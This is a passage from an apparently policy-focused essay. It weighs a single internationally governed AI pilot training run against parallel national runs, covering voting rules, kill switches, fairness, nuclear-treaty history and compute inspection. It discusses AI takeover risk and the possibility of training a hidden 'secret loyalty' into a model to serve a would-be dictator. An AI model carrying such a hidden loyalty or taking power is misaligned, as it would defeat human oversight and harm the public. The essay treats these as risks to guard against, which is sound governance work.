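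At worst, a small group could use the project to stage a coup. They could, for example, train a secret loyalty into the model, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person. This would be harder to detect with fewer independent experts.

They think centralising is probably net bad because of these risks, but they are very uncertain, and they urge anyone who is confident that centralising would be good to be less confident. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if, for example, several projects are impossible to secure against theft, regulation fails to restrain a race between them, or someone finds a robust way to limit a single project's power.

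Critics have argued that a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member, because a thief needs to break into only one. They also argue that more projects, like more runs, mean more chances of disaster.

The most important disagreement is about how likely AI is to take power from humans. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say they have not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the risk of dictatorship. Suppose a single project cut the risk of AI takeover by a quarter but added five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. If the takeover risk was 8%, centralising would remove two points of takeover risk and add five of dictatorship risk. If it was 40%, centralising would remove ten and still add five. On these invented numbers, centralising is the safer choice only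 if the takeover risk is above 20%.

Some people who think AI takeover is likely still oppose a single project. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions but wants many companies at the frontier. He expects safety to come from slowing all of them down. An agreement with a shared compute ceiling already provides much of that slowdown, so a single project would add less safety under the agreement than in an unregulated race.

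A pilot leaves its competitors in place, and it could limit its power further by following one of Davidson and Hadshar's suggestions for making a single project safer. Under that suggestion, the project would do only pretraining and safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would refine them and sell access. An operator without products or customers would have less to gain from staying ahead for a long time.

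### A monopoly owned by several states

By contrast, MacAskill's note on Intelsat for AGI, published by Forethought, tentatively concludes that an international project of this kind is the most desirable of the feasible options. A monopoly could slow down, ban especially dangerous uses, and guard its weights more easily.

Shared ownership is supposed to keep that monopoly from becoming a dictatorship, because each member has reason to fear the others and will insist on checks. MacAskill also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is a safer choice than one leader picked at random. But he names concentration of power among his main doubts when he compares the project with well-regulated private companies.

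His case for American membership makes that doubt more serious. He writes that the United States would get "a monopoly on the development of AGI which it largely controls", and defends this as realistic because the likely alternative is American dominance without any partners to restrain it. That is a good argument for choosing his project over a purely American one, but a weaker argument against a parallel step, in which developers in several states would already have permission to train at the same level.

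### What the votes would allow

Under Intelsat for AGI, votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

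Major decisions need a two-thirds vote, including which company does the work, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put on the values it is trained to follow. The rule is meant to stop the United States from deploying a model against its partners' wishes. The partners cannot use it to make the United States share a model, because together they have only 48% of the vote.

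Even the first protection depends on how the parties count votes. Companies may buy equity but get no vote. If they bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision alone.

MacAskill's main proposal closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' condition, although that condition is the more important of the two.

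The vote that matters most to followers is the one to approve members' own runs above 10^27 FLOP, which the draft does not list among its major decisions. If a simple majority decides these approvals, the United States could block every follower's run for as long as it liked. Requiring two-thirds would not help, because the followers would need more votes and the United States could still veto.

A pilot needs the reverse rule, under which followers may train after an agreed deadline unless a supermajority votes to extend the wait. The United States would then need five other founders to vote for an extension. But four impatient founders could allow training at a level that looked dangerous. To prevent this, the parties could agree in advance on test results that would extend the wait without a vote.

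An AI project could start under American control and share power more evenly later. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes how this happened in the original Intelsat, where the United States dominated the first phase and other members gradually gained influence. Intelsat never had a monopoly, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik. An early lead in satellites also gave nobody the means to overpower latecomers. If a lead in AI did give a project's first members that power, they might see no need to renegotiate.

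### Data centres, switches and split weights

Voting rules matter only if the state that hosts the computers obeys them. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, so that no government could seize it all.

If the American government seized its half of the project's 300,000 chips midway through the pilot, the remaining 145 days of work would take 290 days. The United States could still finish training the model if the seized sites held a complete copy of it, but the other members would have most of a year to respond. Seizing a finished model would be more tempting, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

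Bostrom also proposes developing AGI in companies with shareholders all over the world, so that influential people in the host country would lose money if their government seized one of them. This financial deterrent might stop a government that wanted profits, but it would do less to stop one that expected to gain military dominance.

MacAskill proposes a more direct defence, which is to give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. If any one of them could stop the whole project, a host could not easily take it over, but a member could also stop it out of spite or to extract a concession. If each of the nine members had an independent 2% chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 17% a year.

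Bostrom describes a way to require agreement among several states. Each regularly sends the data centres messages signed with its own cryptographic key, and the data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine founders and a minimum of four messages, six founders would have to stop sending to shut the machines down. The United States would presumably keep sending, so six of the other eight would have to agree. The host could not prevent a shutdown by cutting the cable, because that would also stop the messages. But a government with soldiers in the building might eventually disable the mechanism, and shutting down one data centre would not stop a copy of the weights already running in another.

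These switches also conflict with containment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends cutting the data centres off from outside networks and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. A consortium would have to allow a very narrow connection for the signed messages, or station people from several states at each site with the authority to cut the power.

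The last safeguard is to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine must agree before anyone can use them. This would protect a stored copy against theft or seizure by one state. But for most of the exclusive window, the operator's computers need access to the complete weights, because training keeps changing them and evaluators need a working model to test. The split would be most useful after a failed gate, when the parties wanted to lock a dangerous model away.

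None of these measures would stop six founders from agreeing to use the model against everyone else.

### The people inside the project

The project's own staff are a separate danger. The draft treaty would require members to forbid any model loyal to one country or one person. But a manager who wanted such a model would hide its loyalty, and votes and kill switches are of little use if nobody has noticed it.

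Hastings-Woodhouse's report is about a project run by the US government and leaves concentration of power outside its scope, but several of the project's safety features would help limit it. A board of technical experts would approve training at each new compute threshold, and would vote separately before the project used a new model internally. In a pilot, the board could use that second vote to stop the operator from using the model for research that extended its lead. Safety tests would still require the model, so the board would have to authorise specific uses and auditors would have to check for unauthorised ones.

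Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with an independent panel through a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a detailed plan for responding to an attempted coup by people within the project. The plan might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

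In a national project, these protections mostly depend on one government. They could catch a rogue manager, but they would be much weaker against a president who was part of the plot. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Roosevelt's vice president, Harry Truman, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

A consortium could do better if different states appointed the board members and auditors and received the staff's complaints. It would still have trouble with the coup plan, because the nearest troops would belong to the host.

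### When two governments set the ceiling together

Parallel national runs prevent any one project from being the only one with a model at the new compute level. If developer A's government misused its new model, developers C, D and E would soon have models trained at the same level, along with experts who might notice the misuse.

The five developers are in only three countries, though, so they amount to three centres of power if governments take charge. It is unclear how much a company can resist its government. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while the military was using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* concludes from the dispute that there is no predictable balance between AI companies and the state.

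Among countries with models of equal size, those with more computing capacity have more power because they can run more copies. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If each used all its capacity to run equally demanding models, the United States could run five copies for every Chinese one and fifteen for every European one.

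The two largest powers could also cooperate against everyone else. Two governments that jointly set the ceiling could act much like a cartel, a group of rivals who agree to limit what they produce and keep newcomers out. Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell chip makers to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they did. *Introducing Plan A* explains that this is practical because the factories are in those two countries or in states that depend on them. Developer E could then be allowed to train at the new level but unable to buy chips.

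AI Futures Project's *Plan A* warns that the current race could leave a tiny group, or even one person, in control of the world's only superintelligent AI for some months. The plan is to spread power by publishing research so that dozens of companies can catch up. Kokotajlo accepts that this might still produce an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents", so he wants outsiders to be able to see how each model was trained. Government inspectors alone would not be enough, because a president might be the one secretly ordering developers to make their models loyal.

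Kokotajlo told his interviewer that full transparency would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He claims that Plan A would concentrate power less than the alternatives his team considered, but he does not claim that it would make power less concentrated than it is today.

One critic of the plan objects more generally that governments could take any plan to spread power, keep its controls and drop its openness, and that they would have every reason to do so. This is a serious problem for Plan A, because the two governments could stop publishing research while keeping their hold on the chip supply. It is equally a problem for a pilot, whose owners could keep the ban on other runs and drop the deadline. Kokotajlo replies that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments sharing power, some of them democratic, would be far better than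 one dictator.

Other critics fear surveillance, because governments that monitor data centres might be able to read what people ask their AI systems. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules with the regulation of Xanax factories, which hardly affects anyone outside the industry. The comparison works well for chip makers but less well for data centres, because a drug factory does not hold its customers' private conversations. Zvi thinks the plan reflects a serious effort to limit this danger, and he asks critics to suggest better safeguards.

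A few other states have some leverage over a joint American and Chinese ceiling. MacAskill notes that the countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could threaten to withhold equipment. They could demand a vote on the ceiling in return for continuing to supply equipment. That would make a two-country cartel harder to sustain, although these states might settle for joining it.

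## Fairness among states

The five developers work in three countries, and about 190 other countries have none. An agreement needs many of those countries to take part, if only to turn away developers who want to escape it. A government that thinks the arrangement is unfair could have any of four complaints, and addressing one can make another worse.

### Four meanings of "fair"

A state may want an equal right to train, so that its developers can move to the new compute level on the same date as everyone else's. It may want an equal say in decisions at the gate, or an equal share of the benefits, whoever does the training. Or it may want equal exposure to risk, so that it does not bear the danger of runs that others profit from.

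| Claim | Single pilot | Parallel step |
|---|---|---|
| Equal right to train | No, because followers wait | Yes on paper, but only developers with enough chips can use it |
| Equal say in the gate | Possible, if the consortium shares out votes | Possible, if every party votes on the ceiling |
| Equal share of benefits | Possible, since one project has one set of profits to divide | Unlikely, since each developer keeps its own |
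| Equal exposure to risk | Fewer accidents if the tests are good, but outsiders face one stronger power | More accidents, but several powers to turn to |

Equal risk is a poor goal, because five careless runs could endanger everyone equally. A state like Barbados can reasonably object to carrying a risk that others created for their own profit. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, a pilot with good tests and containment has a 3.9% chance of an accident, compared with 9.7% for five parallel runs. Barbados might prefer the pilot for that reason alone, even without a vote.

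Space law has a partial answer to this complaint. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if no one was careless. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. Either arrangement could include such a rule, though it would be easier to apply to a pilot, because a victim of five parallel runs might first have to find out whose model did the damage. Under both arrangements, payment would not help much if the harm was irreparable.

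### Who could use an equal right to train

The figure of about 75% for the American share of AI computing, which the Oxford blueprint uses, goes back to a count of large computing clusters that Epoch AI made in May 2025. Newer counts measure slightly different things:

| What was counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
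| AI computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | no figure |
| All computing capacity, September 2026 | 46% | 21% |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. The third row comes from the same research, as reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). That article adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. The last row is an estimate by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). It apparently covers all kinds of computing, which would explain much of the difference.

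Wu expects China's share to reach 30% by 2030. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the American share to reach 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). They can't both be right unless they are counting different things. For AI chips, at least, the trend is closer to Bessent's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

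National shares are a poor guide to whether a country could do one very large run, and individual sites are a better one. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. At that size, the campus is one of the largest AI sites in China but has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

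In the five-developer example, a run at the new level takes 290 days on 300,000 H100s. Colossus 2 could do it in about 77 days. Horinger would need almost three years, though the estimate ranges from 20 months to more than six years. Cottier and Bye say two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the three together could finish in about a year if they could exchange data fast enough.

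China as a whole has enough chips for a run at the new level. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the national total, which implies about two million overall. The Oxford blueprint's chart shows only 231,000 for China in October 2025, so the totals depend heavily on what researchers can find. The run would use about 15% of Epoch's implied total. A shared ceiling therefore helps China in a way that an open race would not, because the United States could not use its extra chips for a larger run.

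Most states are nowhere near that position. The blueprint, written by researchers rather than governments, projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and its computing cluster $20.6 billion. It proposes that states pool their resources. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. If those chips were no better than H100s, one site would need up to 870 days for the run, while three together could do it in 290.

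Having chips on national soil may not be enough either. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A European government whose data centres belong to one of them can use its equal right to train only as long as the owner, and perhaps the US government, agrees.

A parallel step would give every state with a licensed developer the right to train. The United States, China and possibly a European coalition could use that right soon, but it would have little practical value for other states because they lack the means to train at the new compute level.

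### What a pilot can offer a state without chips

A consortium can give such a state a vote and a share of the proceeds, neither of which it could get by training on its own. The size of each depends on the consortium's terms.

Existing agencies rarely give every state an equal say. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, all members can attend the annual conference, but a board of 35 does much of the governing. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22 to two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. An AI consortium could copy this formula, which leaves the advanced states in a minority on the board, but the state with three-quarters of the chips might not accept sharing 13 seats with others.

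Requiring consensus gives members equal votes in the sense that any one of them can block a decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, works this way, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. Requiring consensus at a gate would let one state keep all the followers waiting.

Intelsat for AGI, MacAskill's American-led consortium, has the most detailed terms for outsiders. His Forethought note reserves 10% of equity for countries "in good standing", with half divided equally among them and half by population. Countries qualify if they have verifiably not tried to train above 10^27 FLOP without permission and have not attacked members, for instance by hacking.

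Suppose 185 countries with a total of 7.4 billion people qualify, and the project makes a profit of $100 billion a year. India would get about $1 billion, or 70 cents per person, while Barbados would get about $27 million, or almost $100 per person. The nine founding members, with roughly 9% of the world's people, would hold 67% of the equity, although they would also have to invest in proportion. Equal shares per country would be very different from equal shares per person, and MacAskill's formula is a compromise between the two.

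Countries in good standing would also get:

- paid access to those models that the organisation chose to open up
- the right to trade in products made with AI
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- a fair share of newly valuable resources, which the draft treaty leaves undefined

They would not get the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so a country that held only its free share would presumably have no seat. The members would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

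MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to prevent one nation from making every decision. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but less feasible, and vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. He also gives a practical reason for sharing benefits, which is that states that gain from the project have less reason to steal its model weights or race against it.

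Most of these benefits can stop, which is their weak point. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes states without frontier AI as having to choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on another country's models, the supplier can copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they avoid those models, they fall behind economically and militarily. Paid access for countries in good standing is a form of dependency, since members can vote to withdraw it and the dependent country has almost no say in the vote. A copy of the approved weights would be much more useful to such a country, because nobody could switch it off from abroad, but sending copies to 185 countries would end any attempt to keep the model from people who would misuse it.

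### Capable states on the outside

The same terms require some outsiders to give up far more than others. Barbados loses nothing by promising not to train above 10^27 FLOP, because it could not have done so anyway. China would have to give up an existing industry, and France, which is home to the AI company Mistral and is not among the nine founders, would have to give up a smaller one. All three would get a dividend and restricted access in return.

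MacAskill encourages China to join as an ordinary member. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it, and he leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely. China could buy some of the 23% of equity on offer to later members, but even if it bought the full 23%, it would have less than half as many votes as the United States.

A pilot run by such a group would be fairest to the states with the least power to disrupt it, and least fair to those that could build a rival. Parallel national runs treat the capable states alike but give the others very little. Because states differ in power, and not as a matter of justice, an agreement to halt and resume training can survive resentment from Barbados but probably not from China.

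### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States asked its main rival to accept an arrangement that looked much like an international monopoly with an American head start. That January, the UN General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission of the eleven Security Council members and Canada. At the time, the United States had a handful of atomic bombs and was the only country with any.

Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the American plan on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which the plan was based, had concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use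 its veto to protect itself.

Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its full technical knowledge. The problem was that other states would have to accept controls first. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to let foreign surveyors into a closed country while the Americans were still making bombs. The United States would also have had a large part in judging whether the controls worked well enough for it to give anything up.

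Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. A convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and its parties would destroy all their stocks within three months. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violations. A committee would work out methods of control, and the veto would stay. Under this plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

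Neither government did much to reassure the other. The United States exploded two more bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August Truman signed a law that tightly restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. The Soviet Union objected that international owners and inspectors would interfere in its economy, and that without a veto, a majority friendly to the United States would control the authority. The commission did have such a majority at the time. At the end of December, ten members approved a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in June 1948.

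That autumn, the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. Western governments doubted that this meant much, since a ban can start in a day while a system of control takes years to build. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, several of which discuss this failure. One attributes it to the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Another stresses that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and concludes that no proposal that locks in one nation's lead will look fair to its rivals.

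A fairer sequence of steps might still have failed. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may never have intended to stop. The American sequence gave him an excellent reason to refuse, but we don't know whether he would have accepted a different one.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two decades later, most of the world accepted an openly unequal bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.

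In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with it. It also commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

According to Hatz, one work in the review argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty served the superpowers, and they had enough influence to bring most other countries in. It also gave many weaker states something they wanted, since a country that gave up the bomb could be more confident that its neighbours had too.

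Complaints that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unfair are almost as old as the treaty. India never joined, calling it discriminatory, and tested weapons in 1998. China denounced it at first but joined in 1992 as one of the five privileged nuclear-weapon states. The states without nuclear weapons had some leverage at the start because the treaty was to run for only 25 years, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. All five nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the five has joined it.

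A state can also lose the benefits of an agreement after complying with it. Iran had broken its obligations with a secret nuclear programme, and in 2015 it accepted strict limits and inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran continued to comply for a while, then did so less and less.

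### Who gives something up first

In both nuclear bargains, the states that were behind had to act first, and the leading state or states promised to act later. A single pilot imposes the same order, since the followers must wait from the first day and the operator owes them nothing until day 350.

Gromyko would have the leader make the first concession, which the leader will refuse for the same reason. A workable order would probably have each side make a concession at every stage, small enough that neither would be ruined if the other stopped. For instance, the followers' engineers could join the pilot's staff on the day the followers stop. On the same day, the operator's state could put some of its spare chips under foreign lock, to be returned when the followers receive permission to train. The followers should also avoid the concession of 1995. They could have the agreement lapse at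 each step unless the parties renew it, so that an operator that broke its promise once would not get a second pilot.

The nuclear comparison has limits. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb, so any fair plan had to take something away from it. After a halt in training, nobody would have a model at 3 × 10^27 FLOP. An agreement would be easier because no one would have to surrender anything, but harder because the followers would be helping to create a new lead. The parties would also have already agreed to the halt, so they would have at least some of the shared interest in restraint that the superpowers lacked in 1946.

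AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how it can be used. A country without nuclear weapons can still run power stations, and inspectors can usually tell a power program from a weapons program. The same AI model can write accounting software and break into a bank. Giving up frontier training therefore means losing far more ordinary business than giving up the bomb did, and promises of peaceful access are harder to keep. Hatz lists further differences, including the role of private companies, disagreement about how large the risks are, and the speed of change. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Leads in AI currently last months, so a follower asked to wait 350 days could reasonably think it is being asked to give up more than Stalin was.

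A consortium can let follower states use a model without giving them the weights, whereas the United States could not have shared the benefits of the bomb with the Soviet Union without handing one over. The consortium therefore has more room to bargain than Baruch and Gromyko had when they negotiated over atomic weapons.

### What governments have asked for

China's official position favours an equal right to train. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and called for developing countries to have a greater voice. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities.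 A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

Applying these documents takes some guesswork because none of them deals with a ceiling on training or the order of runs. A pilot owned by the United States and eight of its partners looks very much like an exclusive group. China might accept a pilot in which it was a founder with real power over decisions at the gate. A parallel step fits China's stated principle best, and China is one of the few countries with the chips to take advantage of it, while many co-sponsors of its resolution lack them.

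Middle powers have mostly asked for capacity and access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi said that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. About 60 states, including India and China but not the United States or Britain, signed a summit statement that made wider access to AI a priority. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

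The pilot would offer Canada and India very different terms, because Canada is one of MacAskill's nine founders and India is not. Canada would be able to veto decisions together with three other founders. India, which has a sixth of the world's people, would receive a dividend of 70 cents per person and be invited to buy shares.

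## What inspectors must check

China, India and Canada will each want proof that the others are keeping to whatever terms they accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better verification could let the United States and China cooperate on more than they can now.

Inspectors under a stepped agreement must show that nobody is doing a training run the agreement forbids, and they must examine in depth the runs it allows. The search for forbidden runs covers the whole world whether there is one pilot or several national runs, but the work of examining allowed runs grows with their number. If five countries each do a run at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, inspectors have five sets of computers, records and models to check, compared with one set for a pilot, at least until the followers start.

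### The 1946 argument for an international owner

The idea that a single international operator makes inspection easier dates from the first months of the atomic age. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, developed the idea for the US State Department in about seven weeks and became the basis for the Baruch Plan. Its five consultants were three industrial executives, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency.

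The consultants set out to design a system of inspection, but found that much of the work of producing atomic energy is the same whether the product is electricity or a bomb. If states may mine uranium and run large reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what each state intends to do with the output. A single uranium enrichment plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good people would want the job, because it offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

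*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that only an international authority be allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light", and other states could act at once without waiting for evidence of what the uranium was for. The report's consultants also thought that no state could hide the whole path from mine to bomb, because it required so many large and unusual plants.

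Barnard and colleagues' other argument was that an authority that did the work itself would keep up with the science, while one that only policed others would soon fail to recognise new dangers. Inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice, and Barnard and colleagues expected them to learn more from these visits than from a formal inspection.

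### Why a forbidden training run stands out less

The red-light argument does apply to a single pilot. During the exclusive window, any run above 10^27 FLOP outside the pilot breaks the agreement. Inspectors who find one at developer C don't have to ask how careful C was or what its government wanted the model for. Under parallel national runs, the same run is lawful if C has a licence and meets its conditions, so inspectors have to check whether C meets them.

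But a data centre has many more uses than a uranium mine. Millions of chips stay in lawful use during a halt because people keep using existing AI models, and a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whatever they are doing. Followers may also keep training at the old level. On 300,000 H100s, a run takes about 96 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and until then a forbidden run has used no more computing than a lawful one. Inspectors therefore have to know what each large site is running and keep a running total of the computing used, which is the kind of checking the 1946 plan was meant to avoid.

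Inspectors can rule out a training run above 10^27 operations without accounting for every operation a site could perform. In 350 days, a site with 300,000 H100s can do about 3.6 × 10^27 operations, so accounting for three-quarters of them rules out such a run at that site during that period. At a site as large as Colossus 2, inspectors would have to account for about 93%.

The 1946 rule works better when it applies to chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody may keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so an unlisted cluster is a warning sign whatever its owner is doing with it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. It would help inspectors as much with parallel national runs as with a single pilot run.

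Under the pilot arrangement, followers may not train at the new level until day 350. Both arrangements forbid everyone from training above 3 × 10^27 FLOP, before and after that date. A pilot therefore simplifies the rule only for runs between the old level and the new one, for slightly less than a year at each step.

The argument that a pilot run would make inspectors more competent is stronger. By the time the four followers start their runs, the consortium's engineers will have done one themselves. They will know the logs, power use and usual breakdowns of such a run, and can train other inspectors. If the runs happened in parallel, inspectors would be seeing their first run of the new size in five places at once.

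### Thresholds and the search for chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues backs up its ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP with other limits. Developers may use only training methods on an approved list for monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Models that existed when the agreement began may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents makes these rules hard to break on unmonitored hardware.

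Other proposals set different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four, with bans beginning at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would also regulate hardware faster than about 100 H100s and ban anything faster than about 10,000. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The pilot in the example uses 300,000 H100s, so either plan would have to raise its hardware limit before the pilot could start.

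Koopmanschap and Barten divide controlling chips into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips outside those sites. They think current methods could solve the first two. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a known site, and governments could halt production at a handful of factories. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory. Finding existing chips is harder, and it gets more difficult as smaller sites become powerful enough to matter. It has received less attention in the proposals than monitoring known sites.

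Estimates of how many chips inspectors could find vary widely, partly because they measure different things. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI searched public sources for large facilities and identified the sites that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* forecasts that the American and Chinese governments could together locate 98.5% of chips by using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

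Accounting for 98.5% of 20.2 million chips still leaves about 300,000 unaccounted for, as many as the pilot uses. They would be of mixed types and belong to different owners, so they are unlikely to end up in one secret cluster. Sales records also go out of date when chips change hands. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China after years of American export controls.

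Very large runs are easier to find than missing chips because they need very large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is trying to hide them, though this figure comes from a single analysis. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on building permits and company announcements, neither of which is enough alone.

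A training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would be fairly hard to hide. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 24 years to complete it, and one with 100,000 would need more than two. The largest successful attempt to spread training over many small sites reached only about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Better methods will shrink this margin. If each year they cut the computing needed for the same result to a third of the previous year's level, after three years the hidden site with 10,000 H100s could match the pilot's model in about 320 days. This counts against the slowest series of pilots, which takes 12.3 years for seven steps, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites for almost twice as long as under a parallel schedule.

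### Checking a declared run

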